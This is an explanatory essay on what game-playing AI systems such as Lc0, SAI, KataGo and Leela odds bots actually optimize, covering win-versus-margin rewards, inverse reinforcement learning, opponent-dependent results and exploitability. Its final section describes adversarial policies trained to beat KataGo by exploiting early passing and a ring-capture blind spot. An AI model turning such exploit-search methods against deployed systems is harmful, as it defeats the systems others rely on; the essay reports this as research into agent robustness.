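The endings are part of chess, so Lc0's mistakes there prove that its actual basin doesn't match the winning region of the full game. The error rates are much harder to extend to the full game. The tablebase studies weight every position equally, including many that no sensible game would reach, and nobody knows how the rise in errors from three to five pieces continues up to 32. Mistakes also occur in real games. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game against Stockfish in which Lc0 had not found a forced checkmate in five moves after searching more than a million positions.

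Nim's relevance to chess depends on how often parity decides a chess position. Zhou and Riis composed a position in which two groups of pawns behave like small Nim heaps. Lc0's network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%, but a few steps of search found the winning one. Such positions arise in endgames, when a player wants to pass the turn and can't, but they are a small part of chess. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Riis makes the modest claim that impressive performance alone doesn't prove that a system has learned the underlying principle.

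Researchers have no practical solver for Go, even on a 9 × 9 board. Boige and colleagues also trained their simpler agent on this smaller board, but could only compare it with another program. They note that this comparison cannot show how far either is from perfect play.

Dota 2 poses a further problem because a bad decision usually lowers the chance of winning slightly and rarely turns a certain win into a certain loss. The natural measure is therefore the total chance of winning that an agent gives away. If each of OpenAI Five's roughly 20,000 decisions in a game lowered its chance of winning against a perfect opponent by an average of 0.001 percentage points, it would give away 20 percentage points in total, but no test of single decisions could detect such small losses.

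## What does play reveal about the target: the win, the margin or the speed?

Users of Lc0 have reported that it sometimes makes little progress in won endings, which tablebase tests don't count as a mistake. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, a user complained that version 0.24.1 gave away pieces for nothing in won endings and played properly only when the fifty-move rule threatened a draw. Another thread, *Leela endgame training?*, describes aimless play with only three pieces left, even though Lc0 had access to tablebases.

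These are anecdotes, but AlphaZero-style training would explain them. The training score z is +1 for any win, whether it takes ten moves or two hundred. The network therefore learns to give nearly the same value to every clearly won position, and the search does not favor the shorter win. As the move count nears fifty, some moves begin to lead to draws, and the program avoids them. One reply in the second thread blamed "TB rescoring", the developers' use of tablebases to correct the results of training games. This could make the problem worse, because a position would count as won even if the program had failed to win it. But the cause would be much the same, since the corrected score still contains only the result.

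For most of such an ending, the program just stays within a set of positions, as a player defending a draw does. The fifty-move rule shrinks this set until only moves that make progress keep the program inside it, which leads to a win.

### Slow wins and the moves-left output

A better record comes from the 17th season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which ended with a match between Stockfish and Lc0. The programs played each opening twice, swapping colors, and in seven of these pairs White won both games. In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler calculated that Stockfish took an average of 62 moves to win its games in these pairs, while Lc0 took 134.

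Both programs won from the same openings, so the openings can't explain this gap, but the defenders might. A game can be long because the winner wasted time or because the loser defended well, and only Lc0 had to beat Stockfish. Sadler also played out some similar positions and concluded that a fair amount of Lc0's apparently aimless maneuvering had a purpose. The averages therefore don't show how many of the 72 extra moves were unnecessary.

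In game 12, the delays left Lc0 so short of time that it had to play the winning ending on the few seconds it gained with each move. Lc0's network doesn't receive the clock as an input, so it can rate a position as highly as before even as the program runs out of time to find the right moves.

In May 2020, Lc0's developers added an output that predicts how much longer the game will last. They wanted the search to take the shorter route to a win, "hopefully reducing 'shuffling'" (Leela Chess Zero, *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). They also hoped to use the output when generating training games, so that the network would learn to make progress even without the prediction.

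The prediction is a substitute for the distance to win, but it doesn't offer the same guarantee, because the distance assumes perfect play by both sides and the network learns from games that programs played. Suppose one position has a forced checkmate in five moves, but training games from similar positions lasted another 40 because the program shuffled its pieces. Another position has a forced checkmate in 20, and training games from similar positions lasted another 30. A program that follows the prediction would choose the second position, where the win is slower. Making progress in the training games should gradually correct this error, which is a good reason to use the prediction during training too.

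The point at which speed starts to influence the program's play also matters. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, version 0.30 raised the default threshold for using the prediction from 0 to 0.8 and made the effect come in gradually. The threshold applies to the estimated result, on a scale from −1 to +1, so speed now has little influence until one side is clearly winning.

A simpler approach would be to shrink the reward for a win by 1% for every move it takes, but this can also lead the program to take more risks. A win in 10 moves would be worth 0.90 and a win in 50 moves 0.61. If a loss is worth nothing, a 70% chance of winning in 10 moves is worth 0.63, so the program would choose it over a certain win in 50 moves.

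### Winning by half a point

Go has a similar problem with margins. At the end of a game, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White typically gets 7.5 extra points for moving second. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Professional players who studied the games of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, found that when ahead it often made inferior moves and won by a small margin. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to AlphaGo's training, which rewarded winning and ignored the score.

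AlphaGo isn't publicly available, so SAI's developers compared their program with Leela Zero, an open-source program that closely follows AlphaGo's successor. On a 9 × 9 board, Leela Zero won all 200 games against a weak network, and SAI won 194 when set to seek a high score. Two strong amateur players then judged 20 wins by each program without knowing which program had won. Leela Zero won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The judges found no inferior moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's.

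SAI estimates the chance of winning as a function of x, an imaginary number of bonus points:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the predicted lead and β measures how certain that prediction is. Suppose β is 1 and the program leads by 10 points. Its chance of winning is 99.995%, and a careless move that loses three points lowers this only to 99.91%. A search that compares winning chances will barely distinguish the careless move from a good one. If the program instead subtracts 10 points from its lead before calculating the chance of winning, the game counts as even, and the same move lowers that chance from 50% to about 5%.

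Morandin and colleagues varied how much of this imaginary penalty the search took into account. The table shows results averaged across their three strongest networks, playing White. The equal opponent is the same network at its ordinary setting, and the margins are for won games only.

| What the search uses | Wins against a weak network | Average margin | Wins against an equal opponent | Average margin |
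|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real score | 97.2% | 7.5 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| A range from the real score to halfway towards an even game | 96.8% | 12.3 | 61.8% | 11.4 |
| A range from the real score to an even game | 96.5% | 16.6 | 57.3% | 13.6 |
| A range from halfway to an even game | 85.2% | 28.9 | 50.8% | 16.5 |
| An even game only | 80.8% | 31.2 | 43.8% | 15.5 |

Every row uses the same networks without retraining, but the results shift from frequent narrow wins to less frequent wide ones. The third setting more than doubles the average margin against the weak network while barely lowering the win rate, but against an equal opponent it lowers the win rate by about 12 percentage points. The winning chance the program gives up for extra points therefore depends on both the opponent and the setting.

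Rewarding the margin alone is riskier. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains that a small chance of a huge win could then outweigh a near-certain win by half a point. For example, a 20% chance of winning by 40.5 points and an 80% chance of losing by 5.5 give an average margin of +3.7, compared with +0.5 for a certain win by half a point.

*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) trained a program this way. Its best network lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, though it had a clear advantage in several. In balanced positions, it repeatedly passed up a narrow win to attack for a bigger one, and lost. This behavior fits the reward, but the program also stopped improving early in training, so some of the losses probably came from weak play.

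KataGo combines the two rewards. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives its utility for a final margin of x points as

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of each search, b is the width of the board, and c is a weight Wu set to 0.5 and lowered to 0.4 after two days of training. The curve flattens far from x₀, so the term favors likely small gains over unlikely large ones. Wu added the second term to make KataGo more useful for analyzing human games and for playing with a handicap.

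With c at 0.4 on a full-size board, finishing three points above the prediction adds about 0.04 to the utility. One percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02, so KataGo should give up at most about two percentage points to gain those three points. The score term always lies between −0.4 and +0.4, so the narrowest win still has a higher utility than the narrowest loss.

### A set or a ranking?

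Under Flint's definition, a state is either inside the target set or outside it. This suits an agent whose reward depends only on winning, but there is no obvious cutoff for an agent that also values points. One reader who replied to Flint's essay proposed replacing the target set with a ranking of states. A system would then count as an optimizer if it kept moving up the ranking despite disturbances. The reader's example was wanting to travel as fast as possible, which has no target state because a traveler at any speed would still try to go faster.

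Flint answered that nearly every system moves up some ranking, because we can invent one to fit whatever the system does. We could allow only simple rankings, but he found this "quite dicey" and wanted to keep the idea of a system that gets back on track after a push. The reader then described a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone takes the rock out, it stays out, so any ranking that fits must treat both states as equal. We can exclude rankings that treat all states as equal, just as we exclude a target set that contains everything. Flint accepted this and became more open to rankings, if we could measure how tightly a ranking constrains where the system goes.

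His original worry still applies to Lc0's slow wins. The forum user remarked that Lc0 seemed to be torturing the losing side, but those games fit both a ranking that puts longer wins above shorter ones and one that treats all wins as equal. To tell these apart, a researcher could give Lc0 many positions with two equally safe wins of different lengths. It would choose the longer win nearly every time if it preferred long wins, but would show no consistent preference for length if it were indifferent.

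A middle way is to use several nested target sets. In chess, the games an agent wins are a subset of the games it at least draws. In Go, wins by 20 points or more are a subset of wins by 10 or more, which are a subset of all wins. For speed, wins within 20 moves are likewise a subset of wins within 50. Each set has its own basin, so Flint's test applies to each separately. Writing down the sets before the agent plays keeps us from adjusting them afterwards to fit what it did.

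Nested sets describe what an agent achieves but don't fully explain its choices. SAI's ordinary setting is better at reaching "win", and its greediest setting is almost certainly better at reaching "win by 20" against a weak opponent. The right choice between them depends on how much winning chance the extra points are worth.

Draws raise the same issue in chess. Under AlphaZero's scoring, a certain draw is worth 0, and so is an even chance of winning or losing. The gamble is better if the target is "win", and the draw is better if the target is "at least draw". Lc0 lets users set the score of a draw, and lowering it from 0 to −0.2 would make a gamble between a win and a loss better than a certain draw whenever the chance of winning was above 40%. We need numerical payoffs to predict such a choice. Nested sets therefore seem a good way to extend Flint's definition, but not a replacement for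 the agent's payoffs.

### Working back from moves to payoffs

Researchers can read AlphaZero's payoffs from its training formula, but for a human player or a program whose training is secret, they have to infer the payoffs from play. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and it is harder in games because an agent's moves also depend on what its opponent does.

Suppose that an agent chooses between a sharp move and a quiet one, while the opponent simultaneously chooses defense A or defense B, each half the time. A common model assumes that the agent makes better choices more often, but not always:

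log(P(sharp) / P(quiet)) = η × (average payoff of sharp − average payoff of quiet)

The number η measures how precisely the agent follows its payoffs. If η is 1 and the agent plays the sharp move 73% of the time, that move must be worth 1 more than the quiet one on average. It might be worth 1 more against both defenses, or 3 more against A and 1 less against B. Two agents with these different payoffs would play identically against this opponent, however many games we watched. Against an opponent who always chose B, the first agent would still play the sharp move 73% of the time, while the second would play it only 27% of the time.

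*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works out when observed move frequencies uniquely determine the payoffs of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players have m and n moves, the frequencies give m + n − 2 equations, but a full payoff table has m × n entries. With three moves each, there are four equations for nine unknowns.

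Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that the weights are unique exactly when d of the equations are independent. Otherwise, many sets of weights fit equally well, and their method estimates the whole range. They extend the approach to zero-sum Markov games, in which play moves through a series of positions.

We might use three features for a Go program: the result, the margin and the speed. Finding three weights looks much easier than filling in a whole payoff table, but it requires choices in which improving one feature worsens another. If every move that widens the margin also makes the win safer and quicker, an agent that values only one of the three will play the same way as one that values all three.

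The payoffs of outcomes that never occur are even harder to infer. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) gives the example of two hunters who can each pursue a stag or a hare. If both always pursue the stag, we can infer only that neither would gain by switching alone. The payoffs when both pursue the hare could be almost anything. Both pursuing the hare is also stable in the original game, but not under some of the other payoffs that fit the observations.

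An agent's skill also makes its target harder to infer. In the formula above, doubling every payoff and halving the precision η leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, so a careless agent with a lot at stake can look like a careful one with little at stake. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers payoffs and precision together, but has to fix the overall size of the payoffs first. These methods also assume that the agent is reasonably good at achieving its target. Someone who saw only Leela Zero Score's 14 losses would have trouble guessing that its training had rewarded large wins.

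Choosing opponents deliberately can help play reveal the target. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. They prove that in some of these games, no single leader policy reveals enough about the follower's payoffs for the leader to choose well later, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm keeps changing the leader's policy to get informative responses. The leader's remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, so halving it takes about four times as many interactions. They tested the method on a simulation in which rangers learn what poachers want.

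To find out whether a Go program values the win or the margin, a researcher would need to vary its opponents. Some should be weak enough to fall far behind, because a program that values only winning may then start to give points away. Others should be strong enough that playing for extra points is risky, which would show how much of its chance of winning the program gives up for a larger margin.

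## Does the basin depend on who the opponent is?

Changing the opponent can also change which positions a program wins from. In the heap game where players take one to three counters per turn, the player to move is outside its winning region if the heap is a multiple of four, but a good player often wins from such a heap against a bad one.

### Winning from a lost heap

Suppose the opponent picks a legal move at random every turn. With four counters left, the agent's best move is to take one. The opponent then takes one, two or three of the remaining three, each with probability 1/3. If it takes all three, it wins. Otherwise the agent takes what is left and wins, so its chance of winning is 2/3.

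With eight counters, the agent can take one and leave seven. Two of the opponent's three moves leave six or five, and the agent can force a win from either. The other move leaves four, from which the agent wins with probability 2/3. Its total probability of winning is 2/3 + (1/3 × 2/3) = 8/9.

For every four counters added to the heap, the opponent has to find the only correct move out of three on one more turn. If it picks uniformly at random, the agent wins from a heap of 4k with probability 1 − (1/3)^k. If it finds the correct move with probability q each time, the agent wins with probability 1 − q^k.

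| Heap, agent to move | Perfect opponent | Opponent that is right 99% of the time | Random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 2% | 88.9% |
| 12 | 0 | 3% | 96.3% |
| 400 | 0 | 63.4% | Almost 100% |

Against a perfect opponent, the agent loses from all four heaps. Against the other opponents, it does better from a larger heap because the opponent has more chances to make a mistake.

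The result can also depend on the pairing in less obvious ways. A greedy opponent that always takes as many counters as it can has a poor policy, since from a heap of five it takes three and leaves two. But if an agent takes one counter whenever it faces a multiple of four, the greedy opponent takes three every time, which is the correct reply, and the agent loses. If another agent takes two from a heap of eight, it leaves six, the greedy opponent then leaves three, and the agent wins. Both agents can be experts in Zhou and Riis's sense, because every move from a lost position counts as a best move, but their actual basins against this opponent differ.

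Any win from outside the winning region depends on the opponent, so an actual basin is a set of pairs, each with a position and an opponent. If chance plays a part, we can write W(p, o) for the probability that the agent wins from position p against opponent o, and count only the pairs where W(p, o) reaches a chosen minimum.

### AlphaZero, Stockfish and the engines of 2026

AlphaZero won 155 and lost six of its 1,000 games in 2018 against a single opponent, the version of Stockfish that won the 2016 TCEC engine championship. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaZero against a newer development version and one with a strong opening book, and it won those matches. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. These tests make it less likely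 that the main result was peculiar to one version, but all of the opponents were versions of Stockfish.

The starting position also affected AlphaZero's results. In 2017, it won every match from a popular opening when its games as White and Black were counted together. But ChessBase reports that as Black it had 3 wins, 7 losses and 40 draws in one line of the Sicilian Defense, and no wins, 2 losses and 48 draws in the Grünfeld.

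Closely matched engines usually draw from balanced positions. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) had a version of Lc0 play itself 100 times at its strongest settings, and about 95 games were draws. TCEC's organizers avoid this by choosing openings that favor one side and having each engine play both sides. The African Chess Confederation explains that these openings are sometimes too uneven, and both engines win with the favored side. An opening separates the engines only if it is uneven enough to prevent a draw whoever plays, but not so uneven that the favored side always wins.

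Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, 59–41 in the TCEC final held from January to April 2026, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. It was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In the 2018–19 final against Lc0, 81 of the 100 games were draws. The more uneven openings probably explain most of the drop in draws, since the engines have not become worse at defending.

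Lc0 lost the 2025 final 57.5–42.5. In the league that decided the 2026 finalists, it scored 50% against Stockfish but finished behind Reckless. In the thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Uski, 2026), a forum user who looked up the earlier finals found that Lc0 had always done slightly better against Stockfish than Reckless did. He gave little weight to the league result because it came from few games.

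### Starting without a piece

These matches start from positions that either side might hold. *Odds chess*, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, is a better test of whether an agent can win from positions that are lost against correct play.

There is little doubt that these positions are lost, though nobody has proved it because chess is unsolved. Modern engines score an advantage as 1.00 when it gives an even chance of winning. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) puts Black's advantage at about 1.00 when White starts without just one central pawn, and a knight is worth around three pawns.

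Volunteers, including the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, run versions of Lc0 on Lichess that give odds. By December 2025, these programs, known as Leela, had played over a million games. The most careful test took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Prize money for wins and draws gave the players a reason to try, and playing in one place ruled out cheating.

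Leela started 31 of the 38 games without a rook, and won 18 of these, drew eight and lost five, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. It won both games that it started without one knight. Of the five it started without both knights, it won one, drew three and lost one. Its opponents in the rook-odds games were rated from 1900 to 2463, and the highest rated was an International Master, the title below grandmaster. None of them beat Leela with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure of how little a player's moves give away, and some lost with 90–92%.

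In March 2026, Leela played with a different handicap, giving up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. Kaufman promised $300 to the first titled player to score above 50% over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games, so he added a second per move to the players' three minutes. International Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games with the extra time. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, scored above 50%, winning 20–14 overall after losing on his first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 25–32 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. A long game, like a large heap, gives a human more chances to go wrong, although a single mistake rarely loses a lead this big.

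Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 to Leela in May 2025 despite starting with an extra knight (McShane, 2025, *Man and machine*, *Spectator*). He had three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he won the first game, drew two and lost 13, ten of them in a row. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version. Nakamura later lost again, 9.5–4.5, with an extra rook.

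Leela usually won from positions that it would almost certainly have lost against Stockfish. These results are hard to explain unless the basin depends on the opponent.

### Why ordinary engines do worse when behind

Lost positions all have the same value, so a perfect player has no reason to prefer one to another. The same is true of drawn positions. A long search pushes an ordinary engine toward the same indifference. The search gives more and more of its visits to replies that work out well for the opponent, so it eventually evaluates any trap as if the opponent will find the refutation.

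Suppose Leela is losing and can set a trap or play a quiet move. After the quiet move, its chance of winning is 10% whatever the opponent does. After the trap, its chance is 90% if the opponent makes the natural reply and 2% if the opponent finds the refutation. A full search concentrates on the refutation and values the trap at about 2%, so Leela plays the quiet move. But if 70% of human players would make the natural reply and the rest would find the refutation, Leela's chance against them after the trap is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 64%.

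Joshi's method, search-contempt, models the opponent as fallible throughout the search. It searches the opponent's replies normally for a set number of visits, then fixes the proportion of visits each reply receives. If seven of the first ten visits went to the natural reply, the rest of the search gives that reply a 70% probability. Leela's own moves still get the full search. Joshi tested both methods against the same opponent, with Leela playing without a queen.

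| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search: games won | Search-contempt: games won |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Ordinary search gave worse results with 20,000 positions than with 800, which is why the developers had been limiting it. When the opponent's mistakes were held fixed, searching more positions improved results throughout.

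Networks trained on normal chess also struggled with unfamiliar positions, and their play got worse quickly as the developers removed more pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, networks without bishops seemed to play as though they still had them, leaving weaknesses among the pawns.

### Training against imitation humans

The project began with a simpler adjustment called *contempt*. Lc0's network predicts the chances of a win, draw and loss, and contempt shifts these chances according to the players' rating difference. Sadler's *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* gives the example of a user who tells the program that the opponent is 400 points weaker and asks for an opening with the best winning chances. That opening may differ from the best one against an equally rated opponent.

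The developers then trained networks specially for odds games. They started with a strong existing network and had it play a piece down against networks that imitate people, such as Maia, which learned from human games. Kaufman puts the number of training games at between 100,000 and 500,000 per network in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The two sides never switched colors, so the network learned strong play for one color and human play for the other. The search could then look for moves that people tend to answer badly.

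An early network of this kind played 18 games without one of its knights against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, at 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move. It won 14, drew two and lost two. The best earlier record mentioned in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses across three matches with grandmasters.

It isn't clear how much of this skill works only on humans. In the thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), one user suggested that Leela's tricky moves would probably do less well against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, pointing out that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being down nine pieces to eight is better than being down five to four. In his tests, the odds versions were far better than normal engines at giving odds to human-like programs.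 He believed they were also better against traditional engines, by a smaller margin, but gave no figures for this.

Both could be partly right. Avoiding exchanges should help against almost any opponent that makes mistakes, while a trap helps only against those who fall into it. Joshi gives an example of the drawback in normal chess. From a level position, search-contempt advanced a pawn because a brief search of the opponent's replies suggested that White was fine. A longer search rated the resulting position at −0.82, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss.

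### Clocks and volunteers

Most of Leela's million games were fast. Extra time helps the human much more than it helps Leela, which needs only a second or two per move. Leela gave rook odds in blitz to players from the world's top 50 and won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. In the Jerusalem games, where players had 90 minutes, its rating was 2321. Leela Chess Zero puts the effect of the time limit at about 600 points, slightly more than the usual gap between blitz and classical chess. The same person is, in effect, a stronger opponent with 90 minutes than with three. Kaufman guessed that Nakamura, with an extra knight, would be evenly matched with Leela at ten minutes plus five seconds a move.

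The volunteers who play online also choose whether to continue and at what handicap. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorted a large set of these games by handicap, time limit and the player's rating. Its author tended to win slightly more often than the data suggested he should. He thought this might be because people who start winning regularly stop or switch to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing stay interested. Players may also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. A reader added that people resign sooner in unrated games when a rematch is always available. All three effects would make Leela look stronger than it is. A single user with more than a thousand games also caused a bump in the results for players rated 1400–1499.

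The organizers fixed the pairings in Jerusalem, which removes most of this bias, but 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23. Young players often improve faster than their official ratings rise, so Leela's rating of 2321 may be too low.

The opponent's incentives also matter. Leela often allows a draw by repetition when it is far behind. Players in Jerusalem could earn money by accepting such a draw, but in the queen-for-knight challenge a draw did little to help them win the prize, so they had a reason to keep playing and risk losing.

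### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Opponents can't always be ranked from weakest to strongest, because results can be *non-transitive*, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. We then can't summarize the pairs by finding, for each position, the strongest opponent that the agent still beats, as we could if opponents differed only in strength.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that most familiar games contain enormous cycles of this kind. The proof relies on players using their early moves to identify themselves. For example, three chess programs, A, B and C, could each begin with a different harmless pawn move. B resigns when it recognizes A, C when it recognizes B, and A when it recognizes C. The same method works for any number of players with enough distinct signals. If each player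 can send n bits while either can still win, about 2ⁿ policies can form a cycle. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 policies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, and ten minutes of a game like Dota 2 allows at least 36,000.

Nobody would play like this on purpose, and such policies would be weak against ordinary players. Czarnecki and colleagues tested whether less artificial players also form cycles, using eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. For each game they built about 1,000 agents by varying how far a search program looked ahead and the random choices it made beyond that point. They included some agents that tried to lose, then recorded how every agent did against every other. For a ninth game, StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

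They measured the cycling by sorting the agents into clusters. The top cluster contains the agents in a mixture that no single agent beats on average. They removed these agents and repeated the calculation with the rest until none were left. If the agents can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it, every cluster contains one agent. Rock, paper and scissors form a single cluster of three. A large cluster therefore means that many agents of similar overall strength beat one another in cycles.

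In all nine games, the clusters were small among the weakest agents, large in the middle and small again among the strongest. A plot with strength as the height and cluster size as the width looks like a spinning top. Artificial games gave other shapes. Results generated directly from ratings had no cycles, and in Blotto, a game of dividing troops between battlefields, the clusters kept growing with strength.

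The narrow top may partly come from how Czarnecki and colleagues built the agents. In a small game, a search that reaches the end of the game has no random choices left to make, so the strongest agents resemble one another. They acknowledge that their sampling isn't uniform, and that the AlphaStar results may describe AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft II. But *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in over 10,000 online games of Chinese chess between people, with the most cycling at middling ratings.

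We should also expect a narrow top because an agent can beat an opponent that never makes a mistake only from the agent's winning region, which is the same for all such opponents. Weaker opponents can make different mistakes, so one agent may beat some that another loses to.

Cycles also affect training. In another experiment, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a small group of weak agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest agent that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled, with each new agent beating the current group without getting closer to the best agents. Groups above a certain size, which varied by game, nearly always reached the best agents. In the game generated from ratings, a group of one was enough. This is a reason to train against older versions, as OpenAI Five did in a fifth of its games, because an agent that only has to beat its latest self may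 lose to opponents it could once beat.

### Why one rating is not enough

The Elo rating system, the basis of most chess ratings, gives each player a single number. If A has a rating of R_A and B has R_B, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Under the Elo formula, equally rated players each have an expected score of 50%, and a player rated 400 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 91%. The formula can't represent a cycle in which A scores over 50% against B, B does so against C, and C does so against A. That would require R_A to be greater than R_B, R_B greater than R_C, and R_C greater than R_A, which is impossible.

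Ratings can also mislead when there is no cycle. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's results at the longer time limit corresponded to a FIDE blitz rating of 2582. Players rated above that should have won more games than they lost on average, but only Xiong did. Xiong attributed this to practice against the version that gives a full queen, which a rating based on games between humans doesn't measure.

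An amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082, by contrast, did far better against Leela than his rating suggested because he knew how to block the board. In the thread about Nakamura's matches, he described 14 blitz games in which Leela played without a rook. If Leela's rating in such games is 2909, the formula gives him about 0.1 points in total. He scored 2.5 from five draws, the same number of draws as Nakamura. In several games he locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth until the position repeated. Opponents trained to find an agent's weaknesses can exploit them much more effectively than he did.

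Even an accurate average can hide differences in an agent's results against different opponents. Suppose that agent X scores 50% against both P and Q, while agent Y scores 90% against P and 10% against Q. If each plays P and Q equally often, both average 50%. If nine games in ten are against P, Y's average rises to 82% and X's stays at 50%. To describe either agent's basin, we need its results against P and Q separately, from each starting position that matters.

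## What happens when the opponent looks for the agent's weaknesses?

Most of the opponents discussed so far wanted to win a game, and few had time to study how one particular agent loses. An opponent who does study this can play thousands of games to find a single weakness and then exploit it every time.

### Best response and exploitability

An agent's *exploitability* is how far its best response, the opponent that does best against its policy, can push it below the game value:

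E(π) = v − min over o of W(π, o)

Here v is the game value, and W(π, o) is the chance that an agent with policy π beats opponent o from the starting position. An agent with zero exploitability gets at least the game value against every opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) equivalently defines exploitability as how much an opponent's best response wins beyond the opponent's own game value. If two Go players swap colors between games, v is 1/2, so no policy can have an exploitability above 1/2.

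The heap game shows why a high win rate against ordinary opponents does not limit an agent's exploitability. Suppose the opponent faces 40 counters, so the agent can force a win and v is 1. The agent plays perfectly except that, if the opponent has taken exactly one counter on each of its first nine turns, the agent takes one of the remaining seven instead of three. An opponent that moves at random makes those nine moves once in 19,683 games and then has to find two more correct moves, so it beats the agent about once in 177,000 games. An opponent that knows about the mistake wins every time. The agent's exploitability is therefore 1, the worst possible, yet it would almost certainly win every game of a thousand-game test against random opponents.

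A varied pool of opponents isn't enough to rule out weaknesses in an agent. An agent that wins 99% of its games on average can still lose every game to one opponent in the pool, and the pool may not include the strategy that does best against it.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires searching the whole game, which is impossible in Go. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead trained an opponent to approximate the best response. In small games, their estimates converged to the exact values. In large games, a trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which describes a similar attack from the same period, reports that the 2020 opponent won 90% of its Go games against a replica of AlphaZero that played without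 search, and 65% when the replica searched 800 steps per move.

An opponent that is simply stronger can also provide a lower bound on exploitability. Berner and colleagues report that the second Dota 2 agent OpenAI trained won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. If the two sides of the map are equally good, OpenAI Five's exploitability is therefore at least about 0.48. Wang and colleagues instead looked for an opponent that beats a champion program but loses to players whom the program beats easily.

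### An attacker trained against KataGo

Their target was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its network on any position but had no access to its weights. KataGo's policy stayed fixed, so it did not learn from its losses. Their attacker could only place stones and pass like any other player, whereas other researchers had added irrelevant stones to the board.

The attacker started with a random network and trained much as AlphaZero does, with two changes. It played against KataGo instead of itself, learning only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network instead of its own to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so Wang and colleagues started it against an early version of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, they switched to later versions, and then to versions that searched more.

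A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker exploited this by leading KataGo to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

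The researchers trained a second attacker against this patched version, using about 14% as much compute as was used to train KataGo. They considered canceling the run because they doubted it would work, but a few days later the attacker began to win. If they had stopped, they might have concluded that the patch had made KataGo safe.

The second attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99%. It often recognizes the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late. The attacker also beat the original KataGo, without the patch:

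| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
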